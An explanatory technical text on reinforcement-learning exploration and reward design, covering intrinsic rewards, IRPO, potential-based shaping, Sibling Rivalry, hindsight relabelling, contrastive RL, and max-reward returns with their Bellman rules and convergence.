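If an agent trains on the sum of the task reward and an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm generates itself, it can be hard to tell which of the two made an action look good. The bonus also changes as the agent learns. Cho and Tran try to separate the two rewards with Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO), from January 2026.

IRPO starts with a base policy and makes several copies of it. Each copy takes a few gradient steps, usually five, on its own intrinsic reward. These rewards come from a model of how the agent spreads through the environment, and each draws its copy towards a different distant region. IRPO then measures how well each copy does on the task reward alone, and uses the chain rule to work out how a change to the base policy would have affected that result. The update to the base policy is

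Σₖ wₖ ∇J(θₖ),

where θₖ stands for the parameters of copy k after its exploratory steps, J is the return from the task reward, and the gradient is with respect to the base policy's parameters. The weight wₖ is larger for copies with a higher return.

The base policy can itself be poor. In a simplified example with two parameters, the best policy is at (0, 0) and the intrinsic reward pulls towards (0, −2). If the exploratory steps cover half the distance to that point, the base policy settles at (0, 2), because a copy starting there lands on the optimum. IRPO returns the best copy as its final policy.

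Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine tasks with ten runs each: three grid mazes, two mazes for a rolling ball, three for a four-legged robot, and one task with a robot arm reaching for a target. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the legged robot also received a penalty of 1 for falling over or jumping too high. IRPO had the highest final performance on seven tasks and tied with one or two other methods on the other two. PPO with a recent form of random network distillation did barely better than plain PPO in the grid mazes and one of the ball mazes, and it failed completely with the robot arm.

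The best comparison for IRPO is a hierarchical method that used the same intrinsic rewards to guide exploration. It trained a separate policy on each reward in advance, then learned when to switch between policies. It beat the other alternatives to IRPO in five mazes but never learned to reach with the arm, where IRPO did well. Since both methods used the same rewards, the difference must lie in how they used them. The hierarchical method could only choose among its pre-trained policies and a random one, which is too coarse for precise reaching.

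IRPO took longer to train than PPO, at 2.21 hours against 1.62 in one ball maze and 1.12 hours against 0.76 with the robot arm. On several tasks, PPO and similar methods also levelled off after fewer samples, though often at lower performance. The number of exploratory steps needs tuning, because two were too few and ten used more data without improving the result. If none of the copies reaches the goal, the update is still zero.

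The choice of intrinsic reward did not always matter much. When Cho and Tran replaced their intrinsic rewards with the outputs of a random network, performance fell in a grid maze but stayed about the same in a ball maze, with more variation between runs. Most of their tasks involve navigation, where moving far from the start is likely to be useful. It is less clear whether the same rewards would help a robot hand assemble something, and they leave such tasks to future work.

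### When the bonus competes with the goal

A bonus changes the objective for as long as it lasts, so it can keep the agent from going to the goal, just as the reward at the halfway point did. With γ at 0.99 and a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a television whose images keep giving a bonus of 0.01 per step could keep the agent watching indefinitely, even if it knows the way to the goal.

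Bonuses that fade cause a delay instead. With β at 0.1, the count-based bonus falls below 0.01 after about 100 visits to a state, so an agent that can circulate among 1,000 familiar states may spend around 100,000 steps on them before heading for the goal becomes the better choice. A smaller β shortens the delay but gives the agent less reason to look for the goal. Training a separate policy on the task reward alone, as IRPO and Agent57 do in different ways, reduces this trade-off.

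Exploration can also lead to losses while the agent is trying things out. These hardly matter in a simulator, but a physical robot that systematically tries every action will eventually do something damaging, such as falling down a staircase. Optimistic exploration makes this worse because it treats every untried action as good until the agent has tried it.

Better exploration can't correct an objective that favours something other than the goal, such as circling the lagoon in CoastRunners. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns from what it finds, as the DDPG deadlock showed.

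In DeepSea, the penalties along the route to the treasure total 0.01, so the treasure is worth fetching and the agent only has to find it. If the penalties totalled 1.01, the route would return −0.01 and going left would be optimal. An agent with perfect exploration would then reach the treasure once, learn that the route has a negative return, and stop taking it.

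## Do added intermediate rewards and relabelled goals remove the stall or create new ones?

A designer can reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, rather than only for reaching it. Distance is the obvious measure, since many designers already use it to decide whether the agent has arrived. How well it works depends on what lies between the agent and the goal.

### Distance rewards and walls

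The table shows the ball's distance from the target, both in a straight line and along the path, as it follows the corridor of the U-shaped maze.

| Cells travelled | Straight-line distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the reward on each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target. The ball's reward is lower than at the start for the first three cells, and only exceeds its starting value at the fifth. An agent that improves its policy in small steps is therefore likely to learn to stay by the wall, which is a local optimum. The objective still ranks the corridor higher, because with γ at 0.99, following it to the target returns about −10, while staying by the wall returns −200.

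With a positive reward, the objective itself can also cause the stall. If the reward is e^(−distance to the target) and the episode ends at the target, waiting by the wall gives a return of about 13.5, while going to the target gives only 1.7. The best policy is to follow the corridor and stop one cell short of the target, which gives about 36.

Path distance falls by one with every correct step, so a penalty based on it doesn't hold the ball at the wall. But to calculate path distance, the designer has to know the shortest route, which the agent is usually supposed to find. Even straight-line distance can be hard to measure on a real robot. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the reward on how much of the robot's camera image the target fills. This doesn't require the target's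 3D position, but it still doesn't account for obstacles.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tested a distance reward in a maze with several dead ends. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal. Otherwise, it received a penalty equal to its straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the episode. In five runs with PPO, the agent never reached the goal. It consistently learned to go along a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there.

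Distance rewards can also fail without a wall. In another of their tasks, the agent moved around a grid of 169 pixels, all initially off, and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, so the agent never had to move away from the goal to reach it. But an untrained agent switches pixels roughly at random. If the picture has 10 pixels on, a random switch at the start is wrong 94% of the time. The PPO agents soon learned not to switch any pixels.

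### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known failure in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded for progress but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot whose rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

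Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. Their theorem says that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it.

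To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory that starts in s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if it continues forever and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return from s₀ and doesn't change how the policies rank.

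Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to linger at a halfway point. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.1 per step made waiting there worth 10, while leaving for the exit was worth at most 1. Suppose the designer instead gives the halfway point a potential of 0.1 and every other state a potential of zero. With γ at 0.99, the agent receives 0.099 for arriving, loses 0.001 for each step it waits, and loses 0.1 when it leaves. Waiting forever brings a total discounted penalty of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, the same as leaving at once. The agent therefore leaves, because only leaving leads to the reward at the exit.

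The proof also shows where the guarantee can fail. If the simulator cuts off an episode after 50 steps and the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, a term of 0.99⁵⁰Φ(s₅₀), or about 0.61Φ(s₅₀), remains. The agent then has a reason to finish in a high-potential state, and that state could be right behind the wall. The designer can avoid this by setting the potential to zero at the cut-off.

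Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward without this form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks. A designer who knows more about the task may still be able to use other rewards safely.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent may still take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as a choice of initial estimates. With shaping, the error that Q-learning corrects after each transition is

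r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a),

which one can rearrange as

r + γ max[q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

This is the error an agent without shaping would compute if its estimates were all higher by Φ(s). If the two agents start with that difference and see the same transitions, they make the same corrections, so the difference never changes. Because it is the same for every action in a state, both agents choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on differences between the estimates for those actions, such as ε-greedy.

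Shaping can therefore have the same drawbacks as badly chosen initial values. With a reward of 1 at the goal and Φ equal to minus the distance, a state 10 cells away effectively starts with a pessimistic estimate of −10 for every action. If the ball bumps into a wall and stays in place, the estimate for the action it took rises towards −9.9, so a greedy agent repeats that action. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

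Adding a constant to the potential can make the estimates optimistic instead. If Φ is 20 minus the distance everywhere except at the goal, the estimate for the same state starts at 10, and bumping into the wall lowers it to 9.9. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive how such a shift makes shaping more effective without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

Potential-based shaping changes the expected return by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy, so it leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. It therefore can't create or remove local optima in the return. In the corridor with the early exit, an agent that starts with a 50% chance of going right still learns to leave immediately, whatever potential the designer picks. An actor-critic agent may still learn faster with shaping, because a good potential makes up for a critic that is inaccurate early in training.

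Molinghen and Lenaerts found evidence that such rewards can speed up learning considerably. They studied bottlenecks, which they define as the smallest set of transitions that every route from start to goal must pass through. They say a bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the base reward. In their test, several agents had to cross a grid to the exits. Each agent could block laser beams of its own colour to let the others through, but died if it walked into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earned 1, and getting past a laser earned nothing.

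Two methods designed to discover subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better on this task than VDN, a form of Q-learning for teams. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that both methods can identify a subgoal only if reaching it earns a reward. On a smaller map, the researchers used potential-based shaping to reward the team the first time each agent crossed each laser, and VDN learned a good policy much faster. When the researchers delayed these rewards by one to four steps, longer delays gave worse results, although the rewards were equally frequent. Because the shaping preserved the optimal policy, the difference must have come from how the agents learned. However, the designers had to know that crossing lasers was the hard part to place the rewards.

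### Using a second attempt to escape a trap

Trott and colleagues propose a method that keeps the distance reward but discourages the agent from settling in one place. Sibling Rivalry runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal, and each attempt treats the place where the other ended as somewhere to avoid. If an attempt reaches the goal, it earns 1. Otherwise its reward is

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)],

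where s is its final state, g the goal, ḡ the other attempt's final state and d the straight-line distance.

In the U-shaped maze, if both balls end at the start, each gets −2 + 0 = −2. If one reaches the first corner instead, it is 2.83 cells from the target and 2 cells from the other ball, so it gets −2.83 + 2 = −0.83. That is more than it gets when both end at the start, even though the corner is further from the target. The ball left at the start would get −2 + 2 = 0, which is higher still, so the algorithm omits this closer attempt from the update unless it reached the goal or the two balls ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.

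Once one of the two attempts reaches the goal, ḡ is practically the same as g, so the other attempt gets a reward of about zero if it fails. As the policy improves, the agent therefore trains increasingly on the original sparse reward.

In the maze with dead ends, PPO found the goal in all five runs with Sibling Rivalry but never with a novelty bonus from random network distillation. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry also learned to copy pictures and to build small structures in Minecraft, where agents trained on the plain distance reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

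The method was less reliable when distance was very misleading. In the longest U-shaped mazes, nearly every point on the route was further from the goal than the dead end, and success depended strongly on choosing ε carefully. The method also needs pairs of complete attempts at the same goal, which are easy to arrange in a simulator but harder on a robot.

### Relabelling a failure as a success

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn more from failed attempts without adding a distance reward. The agent's policy and value function take the goal as an extra input, so q(s, a) becomes q(s, a, g). After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores the transitions with the original goal. It then stores them again, replacing the goal with a state the agent reached and recalculating the rewards for that new goal.

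For example, suppose the ball sets out for the far end of the U and only gets to the first corner. The agent learns very little from this attempt with the far end as the goal, but relabelling the corner as the goal makes the attempt a success, and bootstrapping can then carry value back from the corner. If the network generalises well, what it learns about reaching the corner may help the agent get to places further along. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, like Q-learning or DDPG, so that it can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

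In the original paper's simplest test, the agent flipped bits one at a time to match a target string and received a reward of −1 on every step until it succeeded. Ordinary deep Q-learning could match strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it could match 50-bit strings, of which there are about 10¹⁵. Relabelling let the agent learn from every failed attempt how to produce some string, and flipping a bit works the same way whatever the target is.

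An agent has less to generalise from in a maze. In Trott and colleagues' maze with dead ends, DDPG with relabelling learned to reach the goal in only one run out of five. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, it found the goal in three runs out of five but never did well. It learned the picture-copying task quickly, but the goals it achieved in the mazes were probably too close to the start for it to learn much about the far end. Relabelling ensures that the data always contain a goal that the agent reached, but the agent still has to reach the one that the designer wants.

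Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes are random. For example, the short route with a pit works 70% of the time. Relabelling turns the failed attempts into examples of how to reach the bottom of the pit, so the only relabelled attempts with the exit as their goal are those that reached it. An agent trained on these alone would estimate that the short route always works. The copies with the original goal reduce this bias but don't necessarily remove it.

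### Contrastive learning without rewards

Contrastive reinforcement learning also uses the states an agent reached as goals, but it doesn't need a reward at all. Its critic gives a score to each combination of a state s, an action a and a possible goal g:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Here φ and ψ are neural networks that each output a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In training, the algorithm picks a state and action from the buffer, together with a state that the agent visited later in the same attempt. It mixes this state with later states from other examples, and the critic learns to pick out the right one. After enough training, the score is

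f(s, a, g) = log q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g),

where q measures how likely the agent is to be at g in the future, with later visits discounted, and ρ(g) is how common g is as a future state overall. Since ρ(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score also has the highest q. Attempts that fell into the pit count as possible futures of the short route, so the critic doesn't learn only from the lucky ones.

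Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, made one change to this method. While collecting data, their agent always tried to reach the single hard goal they cared about, instead of a mixture of easy and hard goals. They expected this to work badly because the critic's scores for a goal should be meaningless until the agent has reached it.

They tested it on three tasks for a simulated robot arm and on a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each of the arm tasks or 400,000 at the maze.

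| Task | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Navigate the spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

The arm learned to move around, then to push the object, and then to pick it up before it had succeeded once. The agent explored less as its success rate rose, without a novelty bonus or schedule. It did much better than agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people.

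Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goal on any of the four tasks, with or without relabelling. It also rarely reached it with dense rewards designed for each task, although its return rose during training. Someone who watched only the return could have thought training was going well.

Liu and colleagues say they don't know why their method explores so well. The method was no longer effective when they replaced the two networks φ and ψ with a single network that took all the inputs together, so the way the critic represents states seems to matter. The policy also did worse when they trained it only on the hard goal, even though it still collected all its data while pursuing that goal. When they gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. So the agent can still get trapped if apparent progress leads to a dead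 end.

Deeper networks appear to help contrastive agents a great deal. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used networks with up to 1,024 layers, when two to five was typical in reinforcement learning. Performance on simulated walking and manipulation tasks rose by a factor of 2 to 50, again without rewards or demonstrations. The largest factors probably come from tasks in which the shallow networks almost never succeeded.

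In tasks with discrete states, the contrastive objective is equivalent to the discounted sum of rewards, with a reward of 1 for each step at the goal. The improvements must therefore come from better exploration and better use of data. An agent that maximises this objective perfectly would still take a fast, risky route when the discount factor gives that route the higher return.

### Dense and sparse rewards in practice

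With a distance reward, an agent can learn quickly but end up with a worse policy, as on the simulated Reacher arm. One option then is to use the sparse reward whenever the agent can learn from it. Vasan and colleagues also trained four physical robots from scratch on camera images, with a reward of −1 per step. Two were arms that had to bring a fingertip or camera close to a target, and two were small wheeled robots that had to find a coloured note or a charger.

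Before training, they checked whether a random policy would meet their rule of thumb of at least ten arrivals in 20,000 steps. One of the arms averaged 13.0 arrivals with a six-second limit per attempt but only 7.8 with a 30-second limit, presumably because it spent more time in unhelpful positions. With the time limits they chose, the four robots averaged between 11 and 19. All four learned their tasks in about one to four and a half hours of robot time, not counting resets.

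On the two arms, policies trained on −1 per step were slightly faster than those trained on a dense reward and stayed on the target longer. This agrees with the simulations, although the speed advantage was much smaller on the arms. The rule of thumb also needs a harder test, because Vasan and colleagues picked time limits that would satisfy it. The robot results therefore show that ten arrivals can be enough, but not that fewer would have led to failure.

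The quality advantage of sparse rewards doesn't appear in every task. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up crystals for experiments. The agent sees a pattern of spots made by X-rays scattering off the crystal. It rotates the crystal by up to ten degrees around each of two axes, and has to bring an axis of symmetry to within five degrees of the beam. The reward for step t was

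100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t),

where dₜ is the angle to the nearest target after step t, with an extra 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. They compared this with a reward of −1 per step and the same 100 at the end. In five runs on a simulated cubic crystal, the agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training.

There are no walls here, so the angle to the target is a good guide to the rotation still needed. The progress reward is also close to potential-based shaping, because the agent loses reward when it moves away. The factor of √t prevents exact cancellation, since progress now adds slightly more reward than the same setback subtracts a step later. But the agent can't gain much from this. If it starts 50 degrees from the target and keeps swinging ten degrees closer and then back, it collects only about 11 over 50 steps, without discounting,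 compared with 100 for arriving.

A designer can also start with the dense reward and switch to the sparse one later. Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlphaCNOT* to build quantum circuits from as few CNOT gates as possible, because these gates are especially prone to errors. Each CNOT gate acts on two quantum bits (qubits), and an n × n table of zeros and ones represents a circuit of these gates on n qubits. Each gate adds one row to another, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, and the goal is to reach the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

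An untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance, so Cossio and colleagues began with a reward based on how many entries were still wrong. As with the wall, an agent that always reduces this number can miss a shorter solution that temporarily increases it. Halfway through training, they switched to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average number of gates on 100 random circuits when the agent had one attempt at each.

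| Qubits | Dense reward throughout | Dense, then sparse | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 10.64 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | Not computed |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | Not computed |

With five qubits, switching removed more than half of the remaining gap to the optimum. When the agent had 100 attempts at each circuit and kept the best, switching still helped on circuits of up to seven qubits, but with eight the result was slightly worse, at 20.62 gates compared with 20.11 without it.

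On hardware where only some pairs of qubits can interact, the average solution got 9% to 15% shorter after the switch, which came 80% of the way through training. This is a weaker test because the agent might also have improved with more training on the dense reward. Cossio and colleagues did not report an agent trained on the sparse reward alone. They describe an earlier system that learned from a sparse reward by starting with easy circuits and moving on to harder ones, so a dense reward isn't the only way to start training such an agent.

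## How does an agent learn to maximise its largest reward instead of the sum?

A distance reward can hold an agent behind the wall of the U-shaped maze because the cumulative return adds up every reward, so even a mediocre position becomes valuable if the agent keeps it for long enough. Veviurko and colleagues avoid this by scoring a trajectory only on its largest discounted reward. This is the max-reward return:

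Ĝₜ = max{rₜ₊₁, γrₜ₊₂, γ²rₜ₊₃, …}

In the five-state chain, an agent that stays in s₂ forever receives discounted rewards of x, γx, γ²x and so on, the largest of which is x. If it leaves, it receives nothing for moving to s₃ and then 1 for reaching the goal, which is worth 0.99 after one step of discounting. The agent therefore leaves whenever x is below 0.99. This threshold is the same whether or not the goal ends the episode, because any later reward of 1 would be discounted further. When the agent maximises the sum, ending the episode at the goal lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.0099.

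The same change fixes the distance reward e^(−distance to the target) in the U-shaped maze, where the episode ends at the target. The table assumes the ball moves one cell per step and γ = 0.99.

| Behaviour | Cumulative return | Max-reward return |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| Stop one cell short of the target | 36 | 0.35 |
| Go to the target | 1.7 | 0.95 |

As the agent goes round the wall, its reward per step drops from 0.14 to 0.06 before rising again. This drop reduces the sum of its rewards but not the maximum.

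### When the maximum changes nothing

The maximum and the sum are equal when an episode contains only one non-zero reward and that reward is positive. The two objectives are therefore identical for the sparsest tasks, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The ball still takes the short route with the pit, and a policy-gradient agent can still settle at the corridor's early exit, because each attempt there earns at most one reward.

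Maximising the largest reward differs from maximising the sum only if there are intermediate rewards or the agent can collect the goal's reward more than once. In the second case, both objectives still rank agents that stop at the goal in the same order, since the sum is the maximum multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). But the maximum gives a ball that rolls through the target as much as one that stops there, while the sum gives it less. The maximum therefore suits tasks where touching the target counts as success, but not Farama's *Push*, in which the block has to stay in place, because an agent that has received the largest possible reward gains nothing more by holding the block there.

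An agent that maximises its largest reward also ignores penalties. In Gottipati and colleagues' grid, the penalty on the way to the largest reward no longer matters. This helps if that reward is the goal, but a robot would also ignore a penalty meant to stop it from falling over.

A reward of −1 per step, with the episode ending at the goal, fails for an agent that maximises its largest discounted reward. That reward is the last one, −γⁿ⁻¹, which gets closer to zero the longer the agent takes, so the best policy is never to arrive. Veviurko and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and some upper limit, and note that a designer can always achieve this by adding a constant. But adding 1 to every reward in this task makes them all zero, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. The designer has to give a positive reward at the goal instead.

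### Replacing the sum in the learning rule

To maximise the new return, an agent needs a counterpart to the Bellman equation. Quah and Quek published the first attempt in 2006. Gottipati and colleagues later found an error in it: the derivation swapped the order of an average and a maximum, which in general changes the result. They proposed a rule of their own in 2020, in which the target for q(s, a) is

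max[r, γ max q(s′, a′)],

where the inner maximum is over the next actions. Ordinary Q-learning has a plus sign where this rule takes the larger of two numbers. Gottipati and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

The two papers applied their rules to financial derivatives and drug design. A chemist looking for a drug needs one good molecule, and the quality of the intermediate molecules hardly matters.

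In the chain, when x is 0.5, the rule gives the step from s₃ to the goal a value of 1 and the step from s₂ to s₃ a value of 0.99. Staying in s₂ for one step and then leaving has a value of 0.98, so the agent correctly leaves at once.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) extends the idea beyond the maximum by replacing addition with a range of other operations, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) defines Bellman operators for a general family of rules for combining rewards. Cui and Yu also point out that the two earlier methods are not guaranteed to converge to the best policy when the outcomes of actions are random.

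### Why the rule fails when outcomes are random

Veviurko and colleagues use a three-state example to show the problem. The agent moves from s₀ to s₁ and receives a reward of 6. It then chooses between a gamble, which gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and a safer option, which gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted.

After a first reward of 6, an agent that gambles gets either 12 or 0 with equal probability. If it gets 0, its largest reward is still 6, so its expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9. The safer option gives either 9 or 7 with equal probability. Both are above 6, so the expected maximum is (9 + 7)/2 = 8, and gambling is better for an agent that maximises its largest reward.

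The rule first computes the average reward for each option at s₁, which is 6 for the gamble and 8 for the safer option. Only then does it compare these averages with the 6 from the first step:

| Option | True expected maximum | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble (12 or 0) | 9 | max(6, 6) = 6 |
| Safer option (9 or 7) | 8 | max(6, 8) = 8 |

The rule ranks the options in the wrong order because, at s₁, it counts the gamble's bad outcome as 0, although the agent already has 6. In general, the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, so the rule's estimates are never too high, but they can be too low by different amounts for different actions.

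This kind of error can cause a stall. Suppose an agent has received 0.5 at a halfway point, where it can stay and receive 0.5 again or try for a goal worth 1. The attempt succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends in a pit with no reward. Without discounting, the rule values the attempt at 0.4 and staying at 0.5, so the agent stays. But the 0.5 it has already received still counts as its largest reward if it falls into the pit, so the expected maximum is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it tries for the goal, compared with 0.5 if it stays.

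The estimates are guaranteed to be correct only if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. PPO samples its actions at random, so the estimates can be wrong even in a deterministic maze.

### Carrying the best reward so far

The agent can avoid this mistake by remembering its largest reward. Veviurko and colleagues borrow a technique from stochastic control theory and give the value function a second input, y, which stands for the best reward so far:

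v(s, y) = E[max(y, Ĝₜ)], starting from state s.

Each episode starts with y = 0. After a transition with reward r, the new value is

y′ = max(r, y)/γ.

The max-reward return discounts a later reward by γ for every step of delay. Dividing y by γ at each step keeps old and new rewards comparable in the same way, without the agent having to count steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 0.5 becomes a y of about 0.505 in the next state. If no reward exceeds y in the meantime, y is about 0.553 after ten steps, and only a reward above that would improve the return.

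Bäuerle and Ott used a similar variable in 2011, z′ = (r + z)/γ, to track accumulated rewards, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) explains. Their objective, conditional value at risk, depends on the average of the worst outcomes, so the agent also needs to know what it has collected.

With y in the state, the rule for the best policy becomes

q(s, a, y) = γE[max(y′, max q(s′, a′, y′))],

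where the inner maximum is again over the next actions. Since γy′ is the larger of r and y, the target for a single transition is

max[r, y, γ max q(s′, a′, y′)].

(The TD3 pseudocode in the paper has y′ in place of γy′. Taken literally, it would make values too high by a factor of 1/γ, or about 1% when γ is 0.99.)

In the three-state example, the agent arrives at s₁ with y = 6. The gamble gives 12 or leaves it with 6, an average of 9, while the safer option gives 8. Because the rule takes the maximum for each outcome before averaging, it now correctly ranks the gamble higher.

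### Why repeated updates converge

The proof that this works follows the usual one for the Bellman equation. Take two different guesses at the value function and apply one round of updates to both. Three operations affect the gap between them:

1. Choosing the best next action can't increase the largest gap. If no action's value differs by more than 2 between the guesses, the best values can't differ by more than 2 either.
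2. Taking the larger of each value and y′ can't increase it. If the guesses are 3 and 5 and y′ is 4, they become 4 and 5.
3. Averaging over random outcomes can't increase it, because an average gap is never larger than the largest one.

The result is then multiplied by γ, so each round reduces the largest gap by at least that factor. The update leaves the true value function unchanged, so any guess a finite distance from it moves towards it. With γ at 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same guaranteed rate of convergence.

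y′ appears both as an input to q and in the comparison. Without the comparison, the true value function would still satisfy the equation, but so would a function that is zero everywhere, and an agent whose estimates started at zero would never learn anything. Bäuerle and Ott's method has a similar problem. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, zero is the only bounded solution to that method's Bellman equation, and the paper proposes a different operator partly for this reason.

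The proof needs γ to be below 1, since otherwise the gap might never shrink. For tasks that end, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) minimises the largest cost on a route and keeps track of the largest cost so far without rescaling it. Its convergence proof instead relies on the estimates staying within fixed limits, and on higher estimates going into an update never producing lower ones coming out.

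### Why the policy also needs y

Under the cumulative return, past rewards add the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next, so the best action depends only on the current state. Under the max-reward return, the best action can also depend on y, the largest reward so far. An agent that starts at s₁ with no reward should take the safer option, worth 8 on average, over the gamble, worth 6. An agent that arrives with y = 6 should gamble, because the gamble is worth 6 + y/2 for any y up to 12 and becomes the better choice once y is above 4.

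The policy therefore takes y as an input, π(a|s, y). A policy given only s has to treat both agents alike. But if nothing in the task is random, the agent does best to aim for the largest discounted reward still available, whatever it has received before, so the simpler rule from 2020 is enough.

Adding y makes the learning problem larger. In a table, 100 levels of y would require 100 times as many entries. A neural network needs only one more input, but it has to learn how values change with y. An off-policy agent could in principle learn more from each transition by replaying it with several values of y, because a known formula gives y′ from r and y. The published algorithm stores only the y that occurred.

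Veviurko and colleagues suggest that the extra input may also help by making the value function describe more than an average. The slope of v(s, y) with respect to y is the probability that no future reward will exceed y. For the gamble, the value rises by half a unit for each unit of y, because the agent has a 50% chance of getting nothing and being left with what it already has. Earlier research found that learning the whole distribution of returns can help agents even in deterministic tasks, but whether it helps here needs a separate test.

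### Using the maximum with existing algorithms

Once y is part of the state, most standard algorithms need few changes. Veviurko and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected max-reward return is proportional to

E[q(s, a, y) ∇ log π(a|s, y)],

which is the ordinary policy gradient with y added to the inputs. They prove a matching result for deterministic policies.

In the max-reward version of TD3, the critic learns from the new target. Their version of PPO changes how the agent estimates whether an action did better than expected. To estimate the return from n steps of experience, it uses

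γⁿv(sₜ₊ₙ, yₜ₊ₙ).

The rewards from those n steps don't appear separately, because y already contains the largest of them. Multiplying by γⁿ undoes the rescaling.

The algorithm also limits the critic's output to between zero and the largest possible reward, then raises it to y if it is lower, so the estimate never falls below the largest reward the agent has already received. The upper limit is easy to set because a maximum can't exceed the largest possible reward, whereas a discounted sum can be 100 times as large when γ is 0.99.

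The new algorithms share two weaknesses with the old ones. The policy gradient is still tiny if the agent almost never finds a reward, and with sparse rewards a deterministic actor can still get stuck as DDPG does.

### Fixed targets at the goal

One advantage of the maximum, according to Veviurko and colleagues, is that the agent relies less on bootstrapping. When it receives the largest possible reward, no later reward can exceed it, so the target equals that reward throughout training. With the sum, if the agent can stay at the goal, the target is 1 plus γ times the current estimate for staying there, and that estimate takes a long time to reach its final value of 100.

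The difference can be large when updates at the goal are rare. Suppose x is 0.5 in the five-state chain, the agent can stay at the goal, and γ is 0.99. The agent updates its estimate for every action once per sweep with a learning rate of 1, except that it skips nine out of ten updates for moving into the goal and for staying there. To simplify the arithmetic, assume it can't move left. All estimates start at zero.

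When the agent maximises the sum, its estimate for staying in s₂ rises towards 50 and equals 50(1 − 0.99ᴺ) after N sweeps. By then, the estimate for staying at the goal has had only about N/10 updates and is around 100(1 − 0.99^(N/10)). It takes roughly 700 sweeps for the estimate for leaving s₂ to overtake the estimate for staying and remain higher. When the agent maximises the largest reward, it needs only one update for the step into the goal, which takes ten sweeps on average. The step before it then gets its final value of 0.99 on the next update.

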